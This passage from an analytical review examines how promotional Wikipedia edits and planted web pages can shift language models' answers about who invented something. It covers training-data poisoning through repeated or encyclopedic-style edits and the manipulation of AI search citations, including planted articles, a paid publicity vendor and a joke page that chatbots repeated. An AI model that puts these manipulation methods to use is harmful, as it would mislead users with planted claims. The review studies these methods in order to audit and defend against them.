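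share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 per cent, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, no model favoured the correct solution, and scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The contrast between random and consistent errors also held in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

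When the errors were consistent, their frequency determined which answer the model preferred. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent. The one exception was a false rule that made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct. This rule did lose some probability to the truth, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for it.

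The more usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, and on the random errors it gave 87 per cent instead of 59. Most of the difference is an artefact of comparing only two answers. Suppose ten pages credit Brandl and ten others each name a different wrong person. A model with no preference for the truth would give Brandl a probability of 50 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent, so it would still favour Brandl in every comparison.

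This is also why promotional edits differ from honest mistakes. A promoter's errors agree with one another, so if the ten wrong pages all name Marlow, the model is as likely to name her as Brandl, even though the number of wrong pages hasn't changed.

Even truth's modest advantage over random errors may not extend to questions of credit. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out the answer to a new problem, but it cannot work out who built a silt wheel from the name alone. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models favoured the original paragraph over its altered version in only 46 to 49 per cent of cases. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

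A large model might still detect that a false credit claim conflicts with other facts, such as the date of a patent, but it would have to connect statements from different documents during training. The 2023 survey reports that training on "A robin is a bird" did not make a model more likely to say that robins can fly, although models could draw the inference when the sentence was in the prompt. That evidence is old, but it suggests that a correct date on one page may not cancel another page's false claim that someone was first.

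### Formal prose and reliable sources

The style of the training text, as well as how often each claim appears, affects which of two conflicting claims a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, each written in a different style, with equal numbers of texts for each. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novelistic version in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, and than the social media version in 60.7 per cent. It gave correctly spelled text a higher probability than text with mistakes in 59.5 per cent. Neither newspapers nor scientific reports had an advantage over the other.

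The preference for newspapers held even when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so their resemblance to newspapers can't alone explain it. Li and colleagues think models learn in pretraining which features of a text go with agreement with other texts. Formal texts usually match what other texts say, so models give their facts more weight. To check this, they added neutral texts that backed one side. When newspapers and novels had equal backing, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when novels had nine times as much, it reversed.

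The styles tested did not include Wikipedia's, and fine-tuning on 1,000 fictional people differs greatly from pretraining. But if the effect carries over, rewriting a promotional edit in neutral, encyclopedic prose may hide it from tone detectors and also help a model learn its claims.

A model might also learn which sources are reliable without being told. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave historical figures random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions that linked an alias to a real name. Every definition began with one of two meaningless strings, one for definitions that fitted the answers (xyz is Cleopatra, and xyz was a queen) and the other for definitions that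 didn't.

In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, each with one of the same two strings. This time all the definitions were true, and no questions rewarded the model for treating them differently. It still answered later questions better when the definition had carried the reliable string, so it had learned to take in more from the source marked by that string.

The effect was small, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for it. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new string than from those with the reliable one. They used only toy data and leave repeating the experiment on real training text to future work.

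In a variation on the experiment, the reliable string was right only 95 per cent of the time. The string influenced the model more than whether a definition fitted the other texts, and the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. If something similar happens with Wikipedia, its general accuracy would make a model more likely to absorb its occasional errors. Developers could also label sources deliberately as a remedy. However, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that, for pages in a model's input, repeating a less credible source could outweigh a more credible one.

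### Rare names

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a small model as it learned six facts about each of many fictional people. Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly picked up general patterns, such as which universities are common.
2. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time while it developed the machinery for looking up a person by name. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.
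3. Finally, it began to link individuals to their own facts.

When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned more slowly about the people who appeared rarely. Real training text is extremely uneven in this way, so models are likely to learn about obscure inventors slowly.

As soon as the model started to learn facts about individuals, it also started to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, so a false answer about an obscure inventor may not come from any page. Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of what it had learned about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. A model's answer about Marlow could therefore change after an update unrelated to her.

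*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of how language models learn rare facts from real data. For each question in a trivia test, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55 per cent of those with 10,000.

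People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had also done badly on them. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

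They also found that questions with few relevant documents in Wikipedia tended to have few in four other training collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Subjects that Wikipedia barely covers are therefore usually rare elsewhere on the web too. Today's models surely know more obscure facts than BLOOM did, but they presumably still know common facts better.

The order of names in a sentence can also matter. Models that train on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. The alias experiments likewise showed no source effect when the real name came before the alias. Marlow's biography might include the sentence "Marlow built the first silt wheel". That trains a model to produce "silt wheel" after "Marlow", but to answer "Who built the first silt wheel?" it must produce "Marlow" after "silt wheel". An edit to the article on the device may therefore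 change the answer more than an edit to the biography. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on Wikipedia edits.

### How much weight Wikipedia gets

Wikipedia made up more than half of the training text for the original BERT, according to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*. Its share has fallen as developers have added more of the web, but they often train on Wikipedia several times.

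*UltraBERT* (2026) gives exact figures for a recent open model. The model's Wikipedia text contains 3.9 billion tokens and goes through training 2.33 times on average, which makes up about 9.2 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens, or 0.5 per cent. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore counts for a bit more than twice as much as one in a source that the developers use once. A collection of mathematical text in the same mixture goes through even more often, at 2.8 times.

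*Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) puts the extra weight given to Wikipedia at two to five times in three older public collections (The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma). Other text can get more weight. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes scoring web pages for quality and repeating the top 5 per cent seven times. A newspaper article in that group would count for more than a Wikipedia article that goes through training two or three times.

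Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their current training mixtures. Wikipedia is almost certainly in them, but outsiders don't know how often an article is repeated, which version the developer copied, or how many paraphrases of it come from other websites.

### A toy calculation

Suppose n exposures in the training data credit either A or B with an invention, and B's share of them is s. An exposure is one pass through training of one document. If an edit adds k exposures for B, its share rises by

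k(1 − s) / (n + k).

The table applies this to an edited article that goes through training three times. The numbers are invented.

| Toy example | Exposures for A | Exposures for B | B's share before the edit | B's share after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous invention | 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Obscure invention | 4 | 1 | 20% | 50% |

The same edit moves B's share by about a quarter of a percentage point when the claim is well known and by 30 points when it is obscure.

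Replacing a name can have a larger effect than adding one. Suppose two independent pages credit A, one credits B, and a Wikipedia article that appears three times in training also credits A. B is credited in one of the six exposures, or 17 per cent. If someone changes the name in the Wikipedia article to B, B is credited in four of the six, or 67 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the model fits the mixture perfectly and that every exposure counts equally. With so few documents, the first assumption is doubtful, as the results for BLOOM suggest. If the model has learned so little about the invention that A and B together get only 30 per cent of the probability and the rest goes to guesses, the edit raises B from 6 to 15 per cent, and most answers name somebody else. The second assumption probably exaggerates the effect too. Zucchet and colleagues note that varied wording is important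 for learning a fact in a usable form, so the model should learn less from three passes over one sentence than from three independent articles.

Promotional editing can therefore skew a model's answers most easily on obscure subjects, but those are also the hardest subjects for a model to learn. The risk may be greatest for moderately obscure subjects, where a model has seen enough pages to answer consistently but too few to outweigh a biased page that is repeated in the training data. Larger models retain rarer facts, so for them the greatest risk probably shifts to more obscure subjects.

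### Tracing an answer to its documents

A search of the training data can find pages that state an answer, but it doesn't show which of them affected the model. TrackStar and MAGIC, two methods of training-data attribution, estimate that effect.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which scores a document's influence on an answer by comparing their gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one per model weight, showing how a small change to each weight would affect the text's probability. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, learning from the document should also make the answer more probable. TrackStar shrinks each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, reduces the parts that are large for almost every text, and rescales the result to a magnitude of one. The influence score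 is the dot product of the two lists, which is higher when they point in more similar directions.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training data. To check the scores, they trained the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring document and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. In a test that used only sentences from Wikipedia, the sentences TrackStar chose raised that probability 1.7 times as much as sentences that stated the fact.

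That is a success for the method but a problem for an auditor, because influential documents often don't contain the claim. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked document was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For an answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top-ranked document was about a gaming podcast.

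Wrong answers are even harder to trace. Only 7 per cent of the top-ranked documents for the model's wrong answers stated the answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. An auditor who runs TrackStar on a false credit claim probably won't find the promotional page at the top of the list.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, approach the problem differently, by predicting what would have happened if a document had been missing. Let f(w) be the trained model's loss on a question when document i has weight w_i in training. In the actual training run, every weight is 1. MAGIC uses the approximation

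f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1).

Deleting document i means setting w_i to zero, so the predicted change in the loss is −∂f/∂w_i. If ∂f/∂w_i is −0.02, the document was helping, and the loss should rise by 0.02 without it. Earlier methods approximated this derivative, but MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through every step of training.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model by deleting random sets of 1 per cent of the training examples and retraining. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions apply only to a model trained from the same starting weights, with the documents in the same order. MAGIC also needs the full details of the training run, which no outsider has for a commercial model.

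### The animal-welfare edits

Brazilek and colleagues used both methods in *Small edits, large models*, the study that comes closest to tracing how Wikipedia edits affect a model. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has made 125 edits adding animal-welfare material to well over a hundred articles, on subjects such as McDonald's, Senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare ("What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?") and 90 general questions about the same subjects ("How many stores does Aldi have?").

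For the TrackStar test, the researchers paired each of 36 edits with another section of the same article. They then used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to rank all 72 texts by their influence on each question. If the ranking were random, about half of the top-ranked texts would be edits. For the animal-welfare questions, edits made up 68 per cent of the top five, 67 per cent of the top ten and 64 per cent of the top fifteen. For the general questions, the share stayed at about 50 per cent.

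For the MAGIC test, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 236 documents, half from the edited articles and half from unrelated Wikipedia articles. They repeated the training with five random orderings. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions all came from the edited articles. For the general questions, about five of the ten did.

The third test used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

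perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8.4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 8.4 equally likely tokens. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the animal-welfare text and another on the unrelated text.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on unrelated text |
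|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on animal-welfare text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on unrelated text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small, coordinated editing campaign can measurably change how models handle a topic, and that their findings already apply to the largest commercial models.

### What the attribution scores could be measuring

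Much of the evidence could reflect a shared topic. A section about battery cages and a question about a company's welfare policy use many of the same words and ideas, so their gradients tend to be similar. TrackStar doesn't require that Llama trained on the edits, only that training on them would move the weights in a relevant direction. Pairing sections rules out the explanation that some articles are better or more popular, but it doesn't separate the advocates' influence from the subject of their edits.

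The same problem is worse in the MAGIC result. If the ranking were random, all ten top documents would come from the edited half about once in 1,250 tries, so luck isn't the explanation. But the other half had nothing to do with animal welfare, so it was unlikely to help the model as much with a question about caged hens.

A better comparison would include animal-welfare text not written by the advocates, such as a company's press release about its hens. If the press release scored as highly as the advocates' edits, the scores would be measuring the topic and not the slant. Brazilek and colleagues list such text as a possible control for future work.

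The perplexity test shows even less about influence. The researchers appear to have tested each model on the texts it had just trained on, and almost any model gets better at predicting those. Testing on new animal-welfare articles would have shown whether the model had learned something more general.

Most importantly, none of the three tests measured a model's answers. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this for MAGIC. A model can get better at predicting a paragraph about Aldi's egg policy and still give the same answer when a customer asks whether Aldi treats animals well.

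Brazilek and colleagues extend the finding to commercial models by argument, without measuring the effect in them. They estimate that a larger training set might dilute the effect 15 to 30 times, then lower that estimate to two to five times because developers give Wikipedia extra weight, the same facts appear elsewhere on the web, and the edits are in articles with plenty of context.

The dilution is far greater when measured against all training text. The edits made up about half of the fine-tuning documents. If each of the 125 edits were 1,000 tokens long, a generous estimate, and appeared three times in training, they would make up about one token in 5 million of UltraBERT's mixture. That share is more than 2 million times smaller than in the fine-tuning.

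This figure is probably also the wrong one to use. As the toy calculation suggests, the edits compete mainly with other text about the same question, and there may be very little text about a supermarket's egg policy. An edit on such a narrow question could matter a great deal even in an enormous training set. The right dilution factor would differ between questions, and the study doesn't estimate it for any.

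The argument that the same facts appear elsewhere partly undermines the conclusion. If news reports and press releases already describe the egg policy, a commercial model could learn about it without the edit. The edit would be one exposure among many, so it would reinforce what the model knows but account for less of it.

The study also has limited relevance to disputes over credit. Its edits were factual and mostly added information about conduct that the articles had left out. A commenter on the LessWrong version defended them as giving a more nuanced picture of their subjects. An edit that replaces Brandl with Marlow has to compete with pages that credit Brandl, and none of the three tests included a contradiction. The edits that ranked highly in several seeds contained specific commitments, organisations and dates rather than vague information such as scorecard ratings. Specificity might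 also help a promoter's claim such as "built the first silt wheel in 1931".

Researchers could test the effect of an edit directly with an open model. They could prepare two versions of a realistic training set that differ only in the disputed sentence, train several copies of the model on each with different random seeds, and ask every copy the same neutral and leading questions about credit. The difference between the two sets of answers would measure the edit's effect without attribution scores. They could also vary the number of independent pages that contradict the edit, from none to several hundred, to see whether the effect shrinks as the toy calculation predicts.

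## When a model looks things up: which page it believes

A chatbot with web search can read a page soon after it is edited, without being retrained. If a user asks "Who invented the silt wheel?", the system turns the question into searches, ranks the results, picks passages, writes an answer and links to some of its sources. A promoter who wants the answer to be Edith Marlow instead of Josef Brandl can try to influence each of these steps, often without editing Wikipedia.

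### From question to citation

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of these steps. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They later sent the main set of questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again and recorded the searches behind the answers. The questions were commercial, mostly about American internet providers, so applying the results to questions about who deserves credit is an inference.

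The study also used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, which can behave differently from the consumer products. ChatGPT cited about two pages per answer in this study, compared with about 13 on the ordinary website in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026).

ChatGPT turned each question into about four short searches, which kept 43 per cent of the question's words. It added a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28 per cent of its searches. Many of these names probably came from the model's weights. If the model named a brand when answering the same question without search, ChatGPT put that brand into its searches 67 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent otherwise.

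A model that had learned Marlow's name in training might likewise search for "Edith Marlow silt wheel" and find mostly pages about her. Search is therefore not an independent check on what the model learned, because a slanted page in the training data can affect what it searches for.

Ranking then removes most of the pages. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44 per cent of the pages it ranked first, but only 3.5 per cent of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Of the pages it retrieved, 97 per cent were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, so an auditor can't find out what ChatGPT reads by googling the question.

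Pages got more citations if they matched the wording of people's questions. Among pages on the same website, those whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better got 15.5 per cent more citations. Lists of frequently asked questions, which marketers often recommend, made no significant difference. A page called "Edith Marlow, inventor of the silt wheel" matches a question about who invented the silt wheel much more closely than a careful history called "Water filtration between the wars" does.

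The system may also read only part of a long page. Commercial developers don't publish their exact methods, but *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that researchers use. It divides a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, converts each window and the question into lists of numbers, and uses these to keep the windows most similar to the question. The system could therefore keep a paragraph that calls Marlow the inventor and leave out a later one about Brandl's patent. It also won't see deleted text unless it is an agent that opens revision histories.

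Short extracts can make compatible pages look contradictory. Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first" came, and the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as separate divisions of the company and its first cars.

The order of the pages can affect which ones a model cites in its answer. Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in eight orders. It cited whichever source came first in 60 per cent of answers and whichever came last in 43 per cent. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

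Names mattered for both. In another experiment, the researchers attached brand names to product descriptions at random and told the models that the pairings were random. The same description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80 per cent of answers under one name and 39 per cent under another. A famous inventor might have a similar advantage over an obscure one with equally good evidence, but nobody seems to have tested this.

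The links under an answer don't always show where a claim came from. In 46 per cent of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named, none of the cited pages named it either.

### How often models cite Wikipedia

In academic studies of AI tools, Wikipedia is often the most-cited website but receives only a few per cent of citations. Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search tools 120 questions in March 2026, and Wikipedia was ChatGPT's top source, with 3.2 per cent of citations. YouTube came first for Perplexity, and Reddit for Google AI and Grok. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia again came first, with 3.6 per cent of all citations.

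Marketing firms have published figures from about 10 per cent to nearly 50. Part of the explanation is what they count. Allaham and Diakopoulos's data can produce three very different percentages:

| What the share counts | Calculation | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | 1,189 of about 32,700 | 3.6% |
| Citations to the 25 most-cited sites | 1,189 of about 7,800 | 15.2% |
| Answers that cite Wikipedia, if none cites it twice | 1,189 of 2,848 | 42% |

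The last row is an upper limit, because some answers probably cited more than one Wikipedia article. The marketing figure of nearly 50 per cent appears to be Wikipedia's share of the citations that went to ChatGPT's ten most-cited sites.

The sources a model cites also depend on the subject of the question. In Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?*, which covers 977 company accounts, Wikipedia's share fell from 1.46 to 0.22 per cent in a year. In Chen and Koudas's main dataset, 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites, compared with 17 per cent of Gemini's. Official company sites received 12.9 per cent of citations in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026). When someone asks who founded a company, the company's "about us" page could influence the answer more than its Wikipedia article.

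Shares also change quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83 to 0.52 per cent within weeks in August 2026, though the firm that supplied the data couldn't rule out a collection problem. Limy's figure for Wikipedia fell from 0.52 per cent in March 2026 to 0.27 per cent in April. That drop also looks more like a change to a product or to the measurements than a gradual loss of trust.

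Google's AI summaries look more like ordinary search in this respect. Pew Research Center found that in March 2025 Wikipedia links were somewhat more common in the summaries than in standard results. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15 per cent of the sources in summaries and 17 per cent in standard results, according to Pew figures quoted by Search Engine Journal.

None of these studies tested questions about credit. Wikipedia's share is probably higher for "Who invented the telephone?" than for "Which broadband provider is cheapest?", since few companies have a reason to write about the telephone's inventor. An auditor should measure it on the audit's own questions and report the percentage of answers with at least one Wikipedia link. That percentage will still leave out answers that took Wikipedia's text from a site that copies it.

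### Invented claims on ordinary websites

BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes the best-known field test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. In February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing a joke page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact, according to dev.ua. Some chatbots said the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", after which they seemed to take it more seriously.

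In May, Google stated in its spam policy that the rules also cover AI answers in Search, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. Google said this only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

The hot-dog claim soon stopped working, at least on Grok. A reader's comment of 25 February under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a Grok response that described the page as deliberately fake. But by then the hoax had been in the news, so Grok could find pages that exposed it. An ordinary promoter's claim about a silt wheel wouldn't get that kind of news coverage.

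Liu and colleagues ran a better test of the method in April 2026. They published 27 articles about three topics on nine platforms where almost anyone can post, such as Medium and YouTube, and included distinctive details that they could recognise later. They then questioned ten AI search tools for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
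|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns cover only tools that had cited an article on the topic, counting from the day each tool first did so. Across all tools and the whole week, 17.5 per cent of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 per cent repeated a planted detail.

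Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion diluted the effect for the opinion topic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the product was as new to the web as the concept. The questions probably mattered too. A tool can recommend other products to a shopper, but it can hardly define an invented concept without using the only pages about it. "Who invented the silt wheel?" would be like the concept question if only Marlow's admirers had written about silt wheels.

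Results differed widely between sites. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week, while Germain's personal site succeeded within a day. The tests used different questions, and his site may have been better established, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

Promoters can also buy this service. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publicise a made-up research topic. The vendor published posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search tool cited a post and repeated planted details within an hour. This was a single purchase, so we can't infer much from it about how often such services succeed.

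An AI answer can cite a page without adopting its claim. The search consultant Lily Ray studied "best of" lists in which companies rank themselves first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83 per cent of AI answers that cited such a list left out the company that wrote it. Ray (2026) argues in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google now appears to separate the pages it cites from the companies it recommends.

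The 83 per cent figure needs to be compared with how often the answers omitted equally prominent rivals of the list's author, though. An answer that names three companies from a list of twenty leaves out most of them anyway.

Google's marketing account told brands in November to stop publishing "top 10" lists, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*. Such lists are easy to recognise, but a biography that wrongly credits its subject with an invention looks like any other biography, and a spam filter would have to check the invention's history to catch the error.

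### Grokipedia and the Pravda network

Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, is still a small source by the available counts. Storyboard18 reported in early 2026 that Grokipedia received 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's citations. Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations in Liu and colleagues' test was at least 160 times higher, although the questions were different.

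AI products differ a lot in how often they cite Grokipedia. In data from the search-analytics firm Ahrefs, most of its citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Storyboard18 reports that Ahrefs also found citations in about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 Copilot answers, but only two Perplexity answers. In AI Overviews, estimated daily mentions peaked at 1,000 in January 2026 and had fallen to 132 by April, according to Stan Ventures, a search-marketing firm. ChatGPT's citations didn't rise and fall in the same way.

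Grokipedia could still matter for obscure inventors, because a single page can make up much of the evidence about them. In November 2025 the LSE Impact Blog (2025) noted that Grokipedia's articles cited only web pages, never printed books. Such an encyclopedia will tend to miss a 1928 engineering journal that isn't online, and to repeat whatever Marlow's company has published. Many early Grokipedia articles were adapted from Wikipedia, so agreement between the two often adds no evidence.

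Other AI-written pages are much more common. Allaham and Diakopoulos used a detector to check the cited pages they could read, and it classified about 16 per cent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot and 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, since the detector missed almost a third of the articles in a test on sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. AI makes it easy to restate one biography in twenty ways, though the text it produces isn't necessarily wrong.

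The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported that links to these sites had appeared in Wikipedia articles and in chatbots' answers. A site that gets into an article's references can gain some of Wikipedia's credibility, even if few people visit the site. But a link in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the answer presented the site's claims as true. Questions about obscure Kremlin talking points will also turn up more of these links than everyday questions do.

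### When the retrieved pages disagree

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) tested how models choose between conflicting pages by giving them real web pages on both sides of disputed yes-or-no questions. A page's relevance to the question strongly influenced the answer, while scientific references and a neutral tone had little influence. These results suggest that a promotional page written around the exact question would have a strong influence on the answer.

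WikiContradict, also from 2024, took pairs of passages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as contradictory. Annotators wrote questions that the two passages answered differently. The models often failed to report the conflict, especially when noticing it took some reasoning.

Cattan and colleagues tested a wider range of conflicts. They collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each, and trained annotators classified how the results related to each other. The right response depends on the type:

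- If there is no conflict, the model should answer plainly.
- If the pages give different but compatible answers, it should combine them.
- If the pages express conflicting opinions or research findings, it should describe the disagreement neutrally.
- If some pages are out of date, it should use the newer information.
- If a page is wrong, it should ignore it.

Most disputes over who invented the airplane are of the compatible kind. In the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded correctly to 83 per cent of questions of that kind, but to only 36 per cent of those with conflicting opinions. In the failures that the researchers examined, models gave only one view or heavily favoured it.

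Gemini could describe a dispute well enough but often didn't recognise that there was one. Its score on conflicting opinions rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the researchers had it identify the type of conflict before answering, and to 88 per cent when they told it the correct type.

The same change lowered its score on questions with no conflict from 78.4 to 74.7 per cent. That is a difference of about six questions, so it could be chance. If the drop is real, it matters more than its size suggests, because most questions people ask involve no serious dispute. Counting only these two types of question, the change would worsen more answers than it improved if fewer than about 9 per cent were disputed.

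Newer models may do better on all of this. The benchmark is also weak evidence about deliberately planted claims, because only five of its 458 questions involved misinformation.

### Five pages, two sources

The rule that copies count as one source also applies to retrieved pages. Suppose a search for the inventor of the silt wheel returns five pages that all say Marlow built the first silt wheel.

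| Retrieved page | Where it got the claim |
|---|---|
| Marlow's Wikipedia biography | Biography published by her company |
| Grokipedia's article on Marlow | Her Wikipedia biography |
| Trade magazine profile | Press release that quotes the company's biography |
| List of forgotten inventors | Her Wikipedia biography |
| Regional history | Diary of a neighbour who saw her workshop |

Four of the pages go back to the company's biography, so there are two independent sources: that biography and the diary.

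The difference is easy to calculate in a simple model. Assume that either Marlow or Brandl built the first silt wheel, that they are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence, and that source i is right with probability r_i. Each independent source that names Marlow then multiplies the odds in her favour by

r_i / (1 − r_i).

If every source is right 80 per cent of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 4. Five independent sources would give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9 per cent. Two would give 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

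Counting the pages separately becomes a serious mistake when there is evidence on the other side. Suppose a sixth page reproduces the 1928 engineering journal that credits Brandl, and such a journal is right 95 per cent of the time. This evidence divides Marlow's odds by 19. Counting the first five pages separately still gives her a probability of 98 per cent, but counting them as two sources gives her 46 per cent, which makes Brandl slightly more likely.

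An auditor can look for several signs of copying:

- unusual phrases or facts in the same order
- the same distinctive mistake, such as a wrong patent number
- references that lead back to the same document
- publication dates that show which version came first

Identical wording is the easiest sign of copying for software to find. A language model can remove it by rewriting the text, but shared mistakes often survive the rewrite. To count the sources, the auditor needs to know only which pages have a common origin, not who copied whom. If that remains unclear, it's safer to calculate the result twice, counting the pages first as one source and then as separate sources.

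An independent source can also be biased. If the neighbour who wrote the diary owned shares in Marlow Pumps, both sources come from people with the same interest in the answer.

Models seem to be influenced by how many pages support a claim. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repetition could outweigh credibility. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 questions with two correct answers. One page supported the first answer, and one to three pages supported the second. As the second answer gained pages, the model's score fell by up to 8 per cent, apparently because it left out the answer with less support. All the pages were accurate, so a model can drop a valid claim just because fewer pages support it.

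### Separate readers

Developers can change how a system handles conflicting pages without retraining the model. For example, Wang and colleagues built a system called MADAM-RAG that has the model read each page separately, so that it doesn't overlook a single page that disagrees with the others.

1. For each page, a separate copy of the model answers the question using only that page.
2. Another copy compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons.
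3. The readers see the summary and can defend or change their answers.
4. The process stops when no reader changes its answer, or after three rounds.

They tested it on RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions about people and things that share a name. Each question has one to three correct answers, and the number of pages supporting each answer varies. They also added up to two irrelevant pages and up to two pages in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one. A response counted as correct only if it included every correct answer and no false one.

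They compared MADAM-RAG with putting all the pages into one prompt, and with Astute RAG, an earlier system that groups pages that agree and chooses the most reliable group. The table gives the percentages of correct responses from Llama 3.3:

| Test | All pages together | Most reliable group | Separate readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, some false pages (FaithEval) | 27.3% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
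| Several correct answers (AmbigDocs) | 54.2% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| Both problems and irrelevant pages (RAMDocs) | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |

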